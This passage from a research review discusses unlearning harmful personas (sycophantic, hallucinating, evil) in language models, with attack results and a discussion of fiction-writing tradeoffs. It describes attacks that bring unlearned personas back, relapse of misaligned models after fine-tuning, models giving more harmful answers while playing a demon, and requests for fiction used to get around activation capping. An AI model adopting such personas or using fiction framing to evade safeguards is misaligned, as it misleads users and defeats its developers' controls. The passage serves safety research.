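where sᵗ is the model's position after the bad instruction, sᶜ is the original model's position after the good one, and m is a safety margin. The penalty stops once the position is low enough. The second goal keeps the rest of the activation close to the one that leads to the good answer, so that the model still has something sensible to write.

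The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A forgetting score of 100 means a judge saw no sign of the persona when the model was told to adopt it, and 0 means the persona dominated every answer. In the attack, another model had five attempts per question to bring the persona back, and the strongest result counted. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, where the original model scored 68.7%.

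| Persona | Original model | After unlearning | After unlearning, under attack | General ability after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100 | 75.5 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100 | 100 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100 | 99 | 64.3 |

The evil persona scored 91.5 under attack, and the scores stayed high through five-turn conversations. Unlearning impoliteness in English also worked in Chinese, French, Spanish and German. Results were weaker for some other models, such as Gemma 4 12B, which scored 77.9 for sycophancy even without an attack.

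High forgetting scores can be misleading. Two older unlearning methods scored over 70 for impoliteness, but only 19 of 250 answers from one and three from the other were coherent enough to judge. Li and colleagues therefore scored answer quality separately. Their own method usually improved answer quality, but it lowered the quality of Llama's answers for the hallucinating persona.

Their attacks used prompts, so they don't show what further training would do to the edited model. Huang and colleagues discuss cases in which harmless training restored material a model had supposedly unlearned. In their own experiments, misaligned models relapsed quickly after recovering. A persona that no prompt can elicit might still return after a little fine-tuning.

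### Writing villains

Novelists want convincing murderers, and players of role-playing games want opponents who threaten them. A fix that left a model unable to write such characters would remove a legitimate use along with the danger.

Developers need to prevent the model from answering sincere questions or making decisions with real tools as a villain, but not from writing a villain's speech for a novelist. Several results suggest that models can write a character without taking on its persona. Lu and colleagues found little drift in writing conversations, and Anthropic's emotion vectors tracked a character's feelings during a story, then returned to tracking the Assistant's.

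But the separation isn't complete. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results suggest that models use much of the same representation for a villain in a story and a villain who is speaking. In Lu and colleagues' tests, models also gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel, although they were told to be the demon, which is closer to a role-playing game than to writing a chapter about a demon.

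The remedies probably differ in how much they affect fiction. Training on ethical advice changes how the Assistant makes decisions, but does not directly train away the model's ability to write villains' dialogue. Activation capping is more likely to interfere with fiction, because "dramatic" and "enigmatic" characters are at the opposite end of the axis from the Assistant. Capping that keeps the model calm with a distressed user might also make a fictional sorcerer sound businesslike. Developers could turn capping off whenever a user asks for fiction, but an attacker could then ask for fiction to avoid it.

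Persona unlearning is the method that conflicts most with role-playing games. Li and colleagues' definition of the evil persona excludes dark fiction, so a model could write a murderer's monologue and still pass their test. But the method trains the model not to answer in character when a system prompt tells it to be evil, which is how a game would set up its villain. They measured whether the model could still play the good counterpart and pass standard tests, neither of which requires playing a villain well. Maiya and colleagues likewise leave creative writing for later work.

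To test whether writing a villain leads a model to misbehave, researchers could have it write scenes with a villain in some conversations and a gentle character in others, then give it an ordinary request or a chance to misbehave. If misconduct was equally rare in both groups, the model could write a villain without acting as one. Researchers could repeat the test after applying a remedy and have readers compare the villains without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

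Role-playing games would need a harder version of the test, because the villain speaks directly to a real person and the scene has no clear end. Partway through, the player could stop playing and ask for help with a real problem, and the test would measure whether the model replied as the Assistant or as the villain.
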